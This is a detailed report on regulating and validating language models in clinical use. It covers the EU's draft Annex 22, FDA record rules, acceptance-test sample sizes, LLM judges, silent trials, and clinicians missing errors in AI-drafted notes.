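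EMA then held a two-day workshop, with an open session on 30 June and a closed review by the drafting group on 1 July. Many of its questions concerned guardrails, which are added controls that block or flag bad output. EMA asked how reliably guardrails catch fabricated data, who controls them when they run on a supplier's servers, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits regardless of guardrails. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from an industry or professional association as lead on each of the six topics, so the open session probably gave more time to arguments for relaxing the ban than to arguments for keeping it.

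EMA expects the workshop to produce a report. Drapeau takes the event as a sign that the ban may soften, but says this is his own reading. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules delivery of a final text to the European Commission for the last quarter of 2026. As of 4 November, the annex was still a consultation draft that included the ban, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

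### Device and record-keeping rules

Existing rules for medical device makers require consistent performance. ISO 13485 is the international standard for their quality systems, and the US device quality regulation has incorporated it by reference since 2 February 2026. The standard requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality systems before first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort in proportion to risk. They must also validate any production process whose results they can't or don't check afterwards, and show that it consistently achieves the planned results. Sterilisation is the usual example, since testing a sealed implant for sterility ruins it.

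This distinction between checked and unchecked output is also useful for language models. If a clinician compares every draft with the chart, that check provides part of the evidence that the drafts are accurate, but if drafts go out unread, the evidence has to come from validating the process. Similarly, under the Annex 22 draft, a manufacturer that tests a model less because a person makes the final decision must monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task.

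The FDA's long-standing definition of software validation is also based on whether software can consistently fulfil its requirements. A potassium analyser might be required to give results within 2% of the true value, and a summariser might be required to include every current allergy. Two summaries with different wording can both meet that requirement, but a summariser that omits the same allergy every time fails it.

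The US rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997 and applies when an organisation electronically keeps records that FDA regulations require. It requires validation to ensure "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance" and the ability to detect invalid or altered records. It also requires time-stamped audit trails that show who created, changed or deleted a record, without hiding the earlier version. An organisation can meet these requirements by keeping the model's output, and Part 11 does not require the model to produce the same text again.

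Most hospital charts fall outside Part 11, but blood bank records and drug trial data can fall within it. If a model fills in a trial form and a nurse corrects an entry, the system needs to keep the original entry, the correction, the nurse's name and the time.

One example of enforcement so far is an FDA warning letter of April 2026 to a drug maker that, according to Drapeau, had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The regulation the FDA cited makes that unit responsible for approving such documents, and it would still apply if the model had produced the same documents every time.

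### AI evidence in drug trials

Hospitals that run drug trials also have to consider what drug regulators expect of AI. According to RAPS (2025), the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 applies when AI produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial, follows seven steps to show that the model is credible for a stated context of use. The evidence the sponsor needs depends on how much the decision relies on the model's output and how harmful a wrong decision would be.

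In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose of a drug with a life-threatening side effect, instead of staying for monitoring. This model needs strong evidence, while one that suggests eligible patients for a coordinator to check would need less. The FDA's framework doesn't require identical outputs in either case.

EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life of a medicine is stricter about late-stage trials. Sponsors must lock and document their models before anyone opens the data used to test the trial's hypothesis, and the models may not keep learning during the trial. Locking a model does not make its outputs identical. EMA and the FDA jointly published principles of good AI practice in January 2026, and EMA (2026) expects to complete more detailed guidance on clinical development in 2027.

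Suppose a trial uses a language model to count bleeding events in patients' notes. If the count changes from run to run, a sponsor could rerun the model and report the count that favours its drug. Identical outputs would prevent this, but the sponsor could still try several prompts and choose among their counts. The sponsor can remove both choices, even if outputs vary, by specifying the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for combining their results in the protocol before anyone sees the data.

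### What identical outputs make possible

The best argument for determinism is that it makes the effect of a change visible. Suppose two runs of a variable system usually disagree on 10% of a hospital's 200 test cases. After the supplier updates the model, 26 labels change instead of the expected 20. Chance alone would produce 26 or more about one time in ten, so the hospital can't tell whether the update had any effect. With a deterministic system, no labels would change between runs without an update, so a single changed label proves that the update had an effect. A clinician can then read that case to judge whether the answer got better or worse.

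Incidents are easier to investigate when the same request always produces the same output. If a summary left out a patient's anticoagulant, staff can rerun the request with one document removed or one date corrected. If the system is deterministic and the drug reappears, they have found a cause. If outputs vary, the drug might have reappeared without the change, so staff need to run each version many times.

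An auditor could also regenerate a disputed summary to confirm that the stored text came from the system, if the hospital had kept the whole configuration, including the model. A match would show where the text came from, but the auditor would still have to compare it with the chart to find out whether it was correct.

### Replies to the strict view

A model can give consistent outputs that are wrong. In the Pharmaceutical Online article on the draft annex, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents. When his review sorted several months of ratings by site, it found that one site's incidents had all been rated medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and this site did packaging, so the words that the tool associated with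 high risk rarely appeared. The company's quality team had approved every rating, but it reviewed them one at a time, and their consistency did not reveal the error.

Identical output also requires identical input, which is rare in practice. A factory's inspection camera never takes exactly the same picture of a vial twice, so a deterministic model may accept the vial in one photograph and reject it in the next. Patients' charts change by the hour, and clinicians phrase requests differently. In the tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, colourful rewording alone made GPT-4o agree less often with physicians. Making the server's arithmetic deterministic would not have prevented that.

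Medicine also already validates processes whose results vary. Ulrich Köllisch, a data-integrity consultant, gives visual inspection as an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*. In the Knapp test, an established method, inspectors examine the same vials many times, and the test records how often they reject each one. A machine passes if its average rejection rate is at least as high as the inspectors' on the vials they reject at least 70% of the time. If inspectors reject three such vials 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, they average 80%. A machine that rejects them 100%, 100% and 50% of the time averages 83% and passes, although it is worse on the third vial. The method measures variation, but its average can hide a weakness, as averages do with language models.

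Klimas, in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)*, asks whether regulators apply the same standard to AI as to people. The comparison is fair up to a point. A hospital's clinicians make different mistakes, so a colleague may catch what one of them misses, whereas a model has the same blind spots in every department that uses it. A supplier can also replace a hosted model overnight, which doesn't happen with staff. Both differences justify testing a model more rigorously than a new employee, but requiring identical outputs would address neither.

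Requiring identical outputs may also make care worse. All fourteen commercial deployments that Suzuki tested produced varying outputs, so a hospital that insisted on identical ones would have to run its own model. If, hypothetically, that model made mistakes in 4% of summaries and the best hosted model in 2%, the hospital would get repeatable outputs but 20 more faulty summaries per thousand. A hospital can measure the actual error rates for its own task.

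### Where determinism is worth paying for

Requiring identical outputs makes the most sense for calculations. When a clinician's plan and a glucose reading determine an insulin dose, only one dose is correct, and ordinary software can compute it identically every time. UpDoc, the cleared insulin app, reportedly computes its doses this way.

There is also some reason to require identical outputs when software acts on a label before anyone checks it, as when it sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. Two patients who send the same message should get the same place in the queue, and if one is wrongly placed, no clinician has looked at the case yet. Accuracy still comes first, since a deterministic sorter that misses one description of chest pain will miss it for every patient who uses that description.

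The argument for requiring identical outputs is weak for notes, letters and summaries that a clinician reads and signs. The signed text is the record, so the patient is not affected if a second run would have worded it differently. The hospital needs to keep the draft, the configuration that produced it and the signed version.

Tracing changes is useful for all of these uses, but mostly during testing. A hospital that hosts its own model could run its test cases in a slow deterministic mode before and after each change, and use a faster mode for live work. This would show which answers the change had altered, though clinicians using the faster mode would sometimes get answers that the tests never produced.

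## Testing a model before it is used on patients

An acceptance test is a trial that a hospital runs on a finished system, with its own records and clinicians, before anyone relies on the output. The FDA has proposed a similar process for device manufacturers, with benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation. For tools that aren't devices, the hospital's test may be the only check not done by the supplier. The hospital should decide what counts as failure before seeing any results, because it is easy to excuse errors in a plausible draft from a system the hospital has already paid for.

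### Fixing the task and the unacceptable errors

"Summarises records" is too vague a description of a model's task to test. A better one is "drafts a discharge summary for adult medical inpatients, from the notes, orders and results of the current stay, for the discharging doctor to edit and sign". From this, testers can work out which charts to sample, which to exclude and whose judgement to use as the standard.

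Clinicians then list the errors they would not accept in any draft, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. They also need categories for errors that nobody foresaw. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, offer a usable set. They separate hallucinations, which are statements that the source does not support, from omissions. The examples here are hypothetical:

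| Error | What the model does | Example in a discharge summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adds something the source doesn't contain | A cardiology appointment that nobody arranged |
| Negation | Denies a relevant fact | "No penicillin allergy" for an allergic patient |
| Causality | Supplies a cause that nobody stated | "Fall due to low blood pressure" |
| Contextual | Joins unrelated topics | Ibuprofen for a sore knee becomes ibuprofen for chest pain |
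| Omission | Leaves out a relevant detail | No mention that the ward stopped warfarin |

Asgari and colleagues class an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as minor otherwise. They also rate risk as device makers do, by combining the likelihood of an error with the harm it could cause. Their harm scale runs from a minor upset for one patient to the death of several. Their lowest likelihood band covers all errors that occur in fewer than 1% of cases, which is too coarse for a busy hospital. With 20,000 discharges a year, an error in 0.9% of summaries would affect 180 patients.

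### Drawing the reference set

The test cases should be a random sample of recent stays from every ward that will use the tool. Testers can add difficult charts, such as very long stays or patients with two similar drugs, but they should report those separately, because a sample with many hard cases doesn't give the error rate on ordinary ones. Before seeing the model's draft, two clinicians list the facts that a good summary of each chart must contain.

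Doctors' original summaries are a poor substitute for this list, because doctors make errors too. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of consultation, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. The doctors' summaries are still worth grading alongside the model's, without telling the graders which is which. Workum and colleagues treat clinicians' performance as the usual standard for each new use. If the doctors' summaries have a major omission in 5% of cases, a hospital that allows the model only 1% may reject a tool that would have improved care.

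Workum and colleagues also recommend checking whether the output follows the hospital's policies and communication preferences and whether it is accurate in the local language, neither of which a benchmark developed elsewhere can test.

The hospital should divide the sample in two. Staff adjust the prompt on the first part and do not use the second until the final test. Otherwise the prompt may fit the quirks of the test cases, and the score will overstate how well the model performs on other cases.

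Hospitals must also test the same system that they will run. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, a 2026 pre-deployment test on admission notes, compared three models of similar size in the same local environment. They differed substantially in how reliably they followed the required format and how they edited the notes. The paper recommends testing with the planned software, prompt, output format and hardware, and starting with automated screening. Software can flag output in the wrong format, missing numbers, and changes in expressions of uncertainty, such as "possible pneumonia" becoming "pneumonia", so that clinicians can focus on errors that need judgement.

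### Grading 450 notes by hand

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, each producing 25 notes from consultation transcripts, nearly all from mock primary care consultations. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4 with temperature zero and a fixed seed. Two doctors, from a pool of 50, checked every sentence of each note against the transcript for hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript against the note for omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

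Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, 84 of them major. Fabrications were the most common type (43%), followed by negations (30%). Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%), of which 286 were major. Omissions were more common, but hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% against 17%). Major hallucinations appeared most often in the plan, which sets out the next steps for other staff and the patient.

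These rates look low partly because they are calculated per sentence, and a note had about 29 sentences. The 450 notes had 84 major hallucinations, or roughly one for every five notes, and 286 major omissions, or nearly two for every three notes. The omission rate is also diluted because its denominator includes everything said in the consultation, relevant or not. Clinicians sign whole notes, so the share of notes with at least one major error is a more useful figure.

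*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a system's measured accuracy depends on what is counted. The system reviewed real patients' records for medication problems, and an expert clinician graded the results. It recognised that a problem existed in every patient who had one (100% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 83.1% of the patients who had none (specificity). But it identified every issue and every intervention correctly in only 46.9% of patients. That last figure would matter to a pharmacist who acted on the full review, though a supplier could truthfully advertise the 100%.

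The 18 experiments also show why even a sensible change needs a test. The counts below are for 25 notes each:

| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with stricter style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extra step that lists the facts before writing the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The style rules included recording all important negative findings and preserving quantities. Listing the facts first made every kind of error more common, even though it sounds like a way to improve accuracy.

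Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, but they took the human error rates from a different study, which may have counted errors differently. They also picked the best set-ups after many attempts on small sets of consultations, the practice that a sealed test set guards against. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, whose own product prompts served as the baseline. Their method is now more useful to a hospital than their error rates, because they tested GPT-4, which is several generations old.

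### How many cases are enough

Suppose the hospital tests 70 summaries and finds no major errors. The true error rate need not be zero. If it is p, the chance that n separate cases all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of 70 cases finds no major errors, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 4.2%, so the system could still make a major error in one summary out of 25. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit.

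| Cases with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Asgari and colleagues' best structured-output experiment had no major omissions in 25 notes. This is encouraging, but with so few notes, the true rate could still be one in nine.

Repeated runs of one case do not count as new cases. If a model misreads an abbreviation in one patient's chart, it will probably misread it again on the next run. Statisticians describe this with a within-case correlation, ρ, which is 1 if all runs of a case succeed or fail together and 0 if they are unrelated. For n cases with m runs each:

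effective number of cases = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Testing 100 cases five times each, with a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same case, gives an effective sample size of 500 / 4.2, or about 119. If none of the 500 outputs contained an error, a tester who treated them as separate cases would report an upper limit of 0.6% on the error rate, when the right figure is about 2.5%. The four extra runs per case add only as much information about the error rate as 19 new patients would, but they are still needed to measure repeatability.

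The same caution applies to other clustered data. Thousands of sentences from a few dozen consultations, or ten summaries for one frequently readmitted patient, provide less information than the same number of independent examples would.

### Setting the pass marks

A rule that allows no errors is simple, but it also fails good systems. Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that major errors occur in fewer than 1% of summaries. It can allow a few errors if it tests more cases:

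| Major errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

Under the strictest rule, a system with one-tenth of the allowed error rate still fails the test about one time in four. The hospital has to choose the row before testing begins. If testers see one error in 299 cases and then decide to continue to 473, the system gets a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

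Different kinds of error usually need different pass marks. The hospital might require the 1% limit for major errors in drugs and allergies, and only compare minor omissions with those in the doctors' own summaries. Ferreira and Rosa recommend matching the intensity of testing to the clinical risk of the use, and simulating the workflow as well as checking the text. No hospital can grade enough summaries to rule out a very rare error that could kill somebody, so it is better to add a fixed check in ordinary software for such errors, such as comparing every drug and dose in the draft with the medication list.

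Overall accuracy can also hide differences between candidate systems. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, a single-hospital study of 54 cases, found that models with equivalent overall accuracy tended to make different types of error. With so few cases this is weak evidence, but it supports setting a separate pass mark for each type of error.

### Testing patient groups separately

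A model's average score across all patients can look good even when its summaries for one group are much worse. Groups worth testing include patients who speak through an interpreter, older patients with long charts, and groups protected by discrimination law. Workum and colleagues cite evidence that models reproduce stereotypes, for example by overlooking smoking in young men and obesity in middle-aged women.

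Small groups need their own sample. If a group makes up 10% of discharges, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 of its members, and 30 error-free summaries give an upper limit of 9.5% on the group's error rate. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free summaries from the group, which would require a random sample of about 3,000. The hospital can review far fewer charts by deliberately drawing extra ones from the group and weighting the results when it calculates the overall rate.

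A hospital needs roughly 1,140 cases in each of two patient groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that one has a 4% error rate and the other 2%. Most acceptance tests are therefore too small to reliably detect a twofold difference between groups, and finding "no significant difference" in a test of 300 cases is weak evidence that the groups have similar error rates. Reading the individual errors is often more informative than comparing rates. If three of five major errors involve patients with interpreters, someone should read those transcripts before the tool goes live.

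### Grading by a second model

If a clinician needs 15 minutes to check a summary against the chart, two clinicians who each grade 300 summaries need 150 hours in total. Many testers therefore let a second language model do some of the grading, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge.

Older automatic measures, which score how closely a text resembles a reference text, are cheaper still, but their scores can improve while the text gets worse. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a 2026 hospital evaluation, tested eight models on writing German letters that explain the decisions of a tumour board, a meeting of specialists who discuss a patient's cancer. Adding an example letter to the prompt improved every automatic score for all eight models. Experts then graded letters by one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, for 25 cases. The example doubled the share of its letters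 with at least one critical error, and the main type of error shifted from language to facts. It probably made the letters more like the references in style, which is largely what the scores measure. Twenty-five cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

A language model used as a judge can at least compare facts, but its performance varies with the question. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) had a model choose the better of two answers to clinical cases and compared its choices with those of doctors. Overall agreement was moderate (kappa 0.583). Agreement on which answer was safer was only 0.311, but the doctors agreed no better with one another (0.306). The overall kappa is a favourable estimate because it was calculated only on the 576 pairs on which all the doctors agreed.

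Finding errors proved harder than choosing between answers. A clinician rejected 10 of 60 items from the group's training data. Two model judges found only 3 of 6 factual errors and 1 of 4 hallucinations, so relying on them could make an unsafe summariser look safe.

A hospital can measure this and correct for it. Clinicians grade a sample, and the testers calculate the judge's sensitivity (the share of faulty summaries it flags) and specificity (the share of sound ones it passes). A standard formula from disease screening then estimates the true error rate:

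true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of summaries as containing errors, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 99%. The estimated true error rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01), or 5.1%. But if the 40% sensitivity was measured on only ten errors, the real sensitivity could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, which puts the true error rate between 3% and 18%. The sample used to measure sensitivity therefore needs many known errors. Since real errors are rare, testers can create some, for example by changing a dose or deleting an allergy in a correct summary, although real errors may be subtler.

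Judges have other weaknesses that testers can check for:

- A judge may prefer whichever answer comes first. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the choice flipped.
- Longer answers can score higher. On one benchmark their best fully open model gained 9.9 points over the model it came from, but only 4.6 after adjustment for length.
- A judge from the same family as the model under test may share its blind spots, so a different developer's model is the safer choice.

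*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, recommends that testers report the judge's model, prompt, validation data and common errors. A judge that reads patients' charts needs the same data protection as the tool it grades. For the final acceptance test, it seems reasonable to have a judge screen the summaries and clinicians grade every one it flags, plus a random sample of those it passes.

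### Shadow deployment

Testing a model on past charts is usually easier than real use, because staff have since filed late results and corrected the medication list. At discharge, the potassium result may still be pending and the consultant's note unwritten. Shadow deployment, also called a silent trial, avoids this problem by testing the model on live cases.

Silent running comes from work on predictive models. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run in 2024 at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, covering 1,052 admissions of children with heart conditions. The model predicted each child's length of stay at admission, the software stored the prediction where clinicians couldn't see it, and researchers later compared it with the actual stay.

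A patient's length of stay becomes known without extra work, but someone has to grade a summary to find out whether it was right, preferably within days, while staff can still explain an ambiguous entry. A ward that discharges 12 patients a day needs 25 days to collect 300 cases. The hospital should also decide in advance what graders will do if a hidden draft reveals a danger, such as an allergy that the ward has overlooked.

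There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as precision, but far fewer checked outputs against what was clinically true on site. One of the review's researchers, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also requires checks for bias across patient groups and stress tests with deliberately difficult inputs at this stage.

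Some evaluations use the term "shadow mode" for a weaker test. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, a single-hospital study from 2026, reports a "retrospective shadow-mode" test on 493 admissions. The model recommended antibiotics for use before the laboratory had identified the infection. Its choices matched a pre-set prescribing framework more often than the clinicians' did, and fewer of them were unnecessarily broad. Because the admissions were already over, the study couldn't show how the system copes with live data. It also didn't measure patients' outcomes, and the researchers say that it shows neither safety nor clinical superiority. Clinicians may also have had good reasons for departing from the framework that weren't recorded in the chart.

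Shadow deployment cannot show what clinicians will do with the output. They may trust it too much or spend longer correcting a draft than they would have spent writing one, and the hospital can learn this only when they start using the model.

### Why published results may not carry over

A benchmark score or the supplier's own trial may not be enough to let a hospital skip much of this testing. Some benchmark questions leak into training data, so a model trained on them may be remembering answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues removed 4,197 examples from their training collection because they overlapped with the tests, and most were test questions from two public medical benchmarks. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also cite research in which models with near-perfect scores on licensing exams did markedly worse on tasks from real practice.

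*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* warns that another hospital's note style and laboratory panels make extraction less accurate and can change recommendations without anyone noticing.

A system can be less useful at a second site even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because fewer patients there may have the problem it detects. Suppose the medication reviewer tested by Normand and colleagues kept its 100% sensitivity and 83.1% specificity at both sites. If 700 of 1,000 patients at the first site had a medication problem, it would flag all 700 and about 51 others, so 93% of its alerts would be right. If only 100 of 1,000 patients at the second site had a problem, it would flag those 100 and about 152 others. Only 40% of its alerts would then be right, and pharmacists there would probably start to ignore them.

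Suppliers' evidence may also be thin. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covered 36 commercial devices that analyse eye images. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence. Of the 131 studies of the other 29, only 38% were independent of the manufacturer, 27% reported the version of the model and 22% calculated a sample size. These devices don't use language models, but they went through device regulation, so there is no obvious reason to expect better evidence for a note-drafting tool that didn't.

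For language models, the standard for disclosure is TRIPOD-LLM, from Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It is a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 and 32 apply to every study. Among other things, authors should disclose:

- the model's name, version and last date of training, and for closed models the date on which they ran it
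- the prompts, how the authors developed them and on what data
- settings such as seed, temperature and maximum length
- the dates of the oldest and newest text in the test data
- the graders' qualifications, their instructions and how far they agreed
- funding, conflicts of interest, and whether data and code are available

A hospital can send the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to a supplier and learn from any items left unanswered. But the checklist covers how a study is reported, so a study can satisfy every item and still describe a poor system. Full disclosure doesn't guarantee that others can repeat the work either. Asgari and colleagues published their exact model version, seed and prompts, but another team can rerun the experiments only while the supplier still offers that version.

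Published evaluations also leave out much of what a hospital needs to know. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (2026) reviewed 247 evaluations and sorted their measurements into areas. Accuracy appeared in 143, robustness in 17, privacy in 2 and security in none. These counts may be out of date or inexact, because the literature search ended in January 2025 and a language model did the sorting without a check by human raters. Words such as "concise" and "comprehensive" counted towards fairness, which probably explains why fairness came second, with 93 studies. Even so, better coding seems unlikely to raise the privacy count much.

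### How many hospitals test, and why small ones don't

The best national figures are for predictive AI, such as software that estimates the risk of readmission. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) covers US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. The shares that had evaluated most or all of their models were 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% a year earlier. Another 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, although each hospital was supposed to choose the person who knew most about its technology to answer the survey.

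Using the same survey, Everson and colleagues found that the hospitals that tested their predictive models most carefully were not the first to adopt generative AI. About a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of three things for most of their models: testing accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after launch. Of these hospitals, 28% already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that did one of the three and 40% of those that did all three. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to start within a year, so they may have been taking longer to prepare.

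UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports a more recent survey of just over two dozen health-system leaders about AI tools in general. Of these leaders, 92% said they evaluated outside suppliers' tools before use, but only 44% had a dedicated environment for it, and the methods ranged from formal protocols to informal pilots. They named shortages of resources, time and specialists as the main barriers to adopting AI. The sample is very small, and UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, promotes its own testing platform in the same announcement.

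Small, rural and independent hospitals test less, according to Chang and colleagues. Money is part of the reason, but so is the time it takes to collect enough cases. A hospital that discharges two patients a day needs 150 days to collect 300 cases and more than four years to collect 3,000. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper on a kidney-imaging tool, lists what a site needs: enough patients to finish in a reasonable time, staff who understand AI, and somewhere to store the data and the model. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* finds that rural sites have too little data, often of poor quality, and lack the necessary technical infrastructure.

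Hospitals that use the same tool in the same configuration could pool their cases to look for rare errors. Each hospital would still have to check that the tool can read that hospital's charts, but this takes far fewer cases. If 59 local summaries contain no major error, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of summaries would contain one. A sample of that size is enough to detect a tool that regularly misreads the local medication list.

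## Clinicians checking the output

A summariser that passes its acceptance test may still make a major error in up to one summary in a hundred, and most hospitals rely on the clinician who signs the summary to catch it. Researchers have studied this check by planting errors in a model's output and counting how many of them clinicians miss, or by comparing drafts with the notes that clinicians finally signed.

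### What the check has to catch

An AI scribe is a note drafter that works from a recording of the visit. When the University of California, Davis, tried one for two months in 2024, the 31 physicians in the pilot rated 356 drafts of their own consultations, as *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) describes. These were among the errors they considered most dangerous:

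- The draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was never the plan.
- It gave the wrong dose of a medicine.
- It left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.
- It wrongly said that the patient should stay on the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

Another draft listed an anxiety drug as the patient's when it belonged to the patient's spouse. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review, explains that such errors can happen when the software captures every word correctly but assigns some to the wrong speaker. A clinician's question may then be recorded as a symptom the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own.

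These mistakes often read well. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes and found that notes of telephone consultations sometimes presented the patient's own account as a physical examination, which can't be done by telephone. At a National Academies workshop in April 2026 (the slides open with John Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*), the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They agreed to stop it, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

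Advice can match its source and still be wrong for the patient. For example, a summary might recommend the standard dose of a blood thinner, quoting the guideline correctly, for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. Comparing the summary with the guideline wouldn't reveal the problem, so the clinician also has to check the dose against the patient's kidney function.

### Why omissions are the hardest to see

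A clinician can see a wrong dose on the screen, but noticing a missing allergy requires knowing what should be there, from memory or another source. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, make this point about signed notes and add that the omission then spreads. If a draft leaves out breathlessness, the next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it, and later referrals and AI summaries may draw on the incomplete note.

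Clinicians who were in the room fill many gaps in the drafts. Omissions were the most common fault in the UC Davis pilot, where physicians reported them in 18% of drafts, usually within hours of the visit. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used a scribe for 248 patients. They added a median of 50 words to drafts of about 168 words and deleted a median of zero. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates from 30,000 encounters that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a clinician may have added a rash that they saw but nobody mentioned aloud.

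A doctor who reads a summary of two years of notes wasn't present for most of the care described, so they can't check most of it from memory. The only sure way to find a missing allergy is to read the chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Review is therefore probably weakest for record summaries and nursing handovers, even though they may look easier to check than a long visit note.

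### Experiments on how much clinicians miss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias: people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. Most of the experiments concern the second form.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Blinded assessors scored diagnostic reasoning at 73.3% in the group given flawed suggestions and 84.9% in the group given sound ones, a gap of 14 percentage points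 after adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the first group and 90.5% in the second.

These averages include three cases in which both groups saw correct suggestions. If the whole gap in first-choice diagnoses arose in the other three, it was about 29 points there. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Because the comparison group saw correct suggestions, part of the gap may be help that the other group didn't get. The trial shows that wrong suggestions are worse than correct ones, but it doesn't show whether they are worse than no suggestions.

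The largest effect comes from radiology. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The percentages show how often the readers chose the correct category:

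| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Reading an image is a different task from checking a note, and a hospital is unlikely to keep a tool that is wrong 30% of the time. It isn't clear which way the high error rate biases the result, but readers might miss rarer errors more easily because they have less reason to be suspicious.

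There is more evidence on how much doctors change AI-drafted replies to patients than on how much they miss. In the *Editing with AI* (2025) experiment, doctors who could edit AI-drafted answers changed only 34 of 144 (23.6%), mostly to shorten them. The researchers planted no errors, so the unchanged answers may have been good, and this group's answers did score better than those doctors wrote themselves. But one doctor said they left a draft alone because it was "not completely wrong", which is worrying because doctors would normally apply a much higher standard to their own letters.

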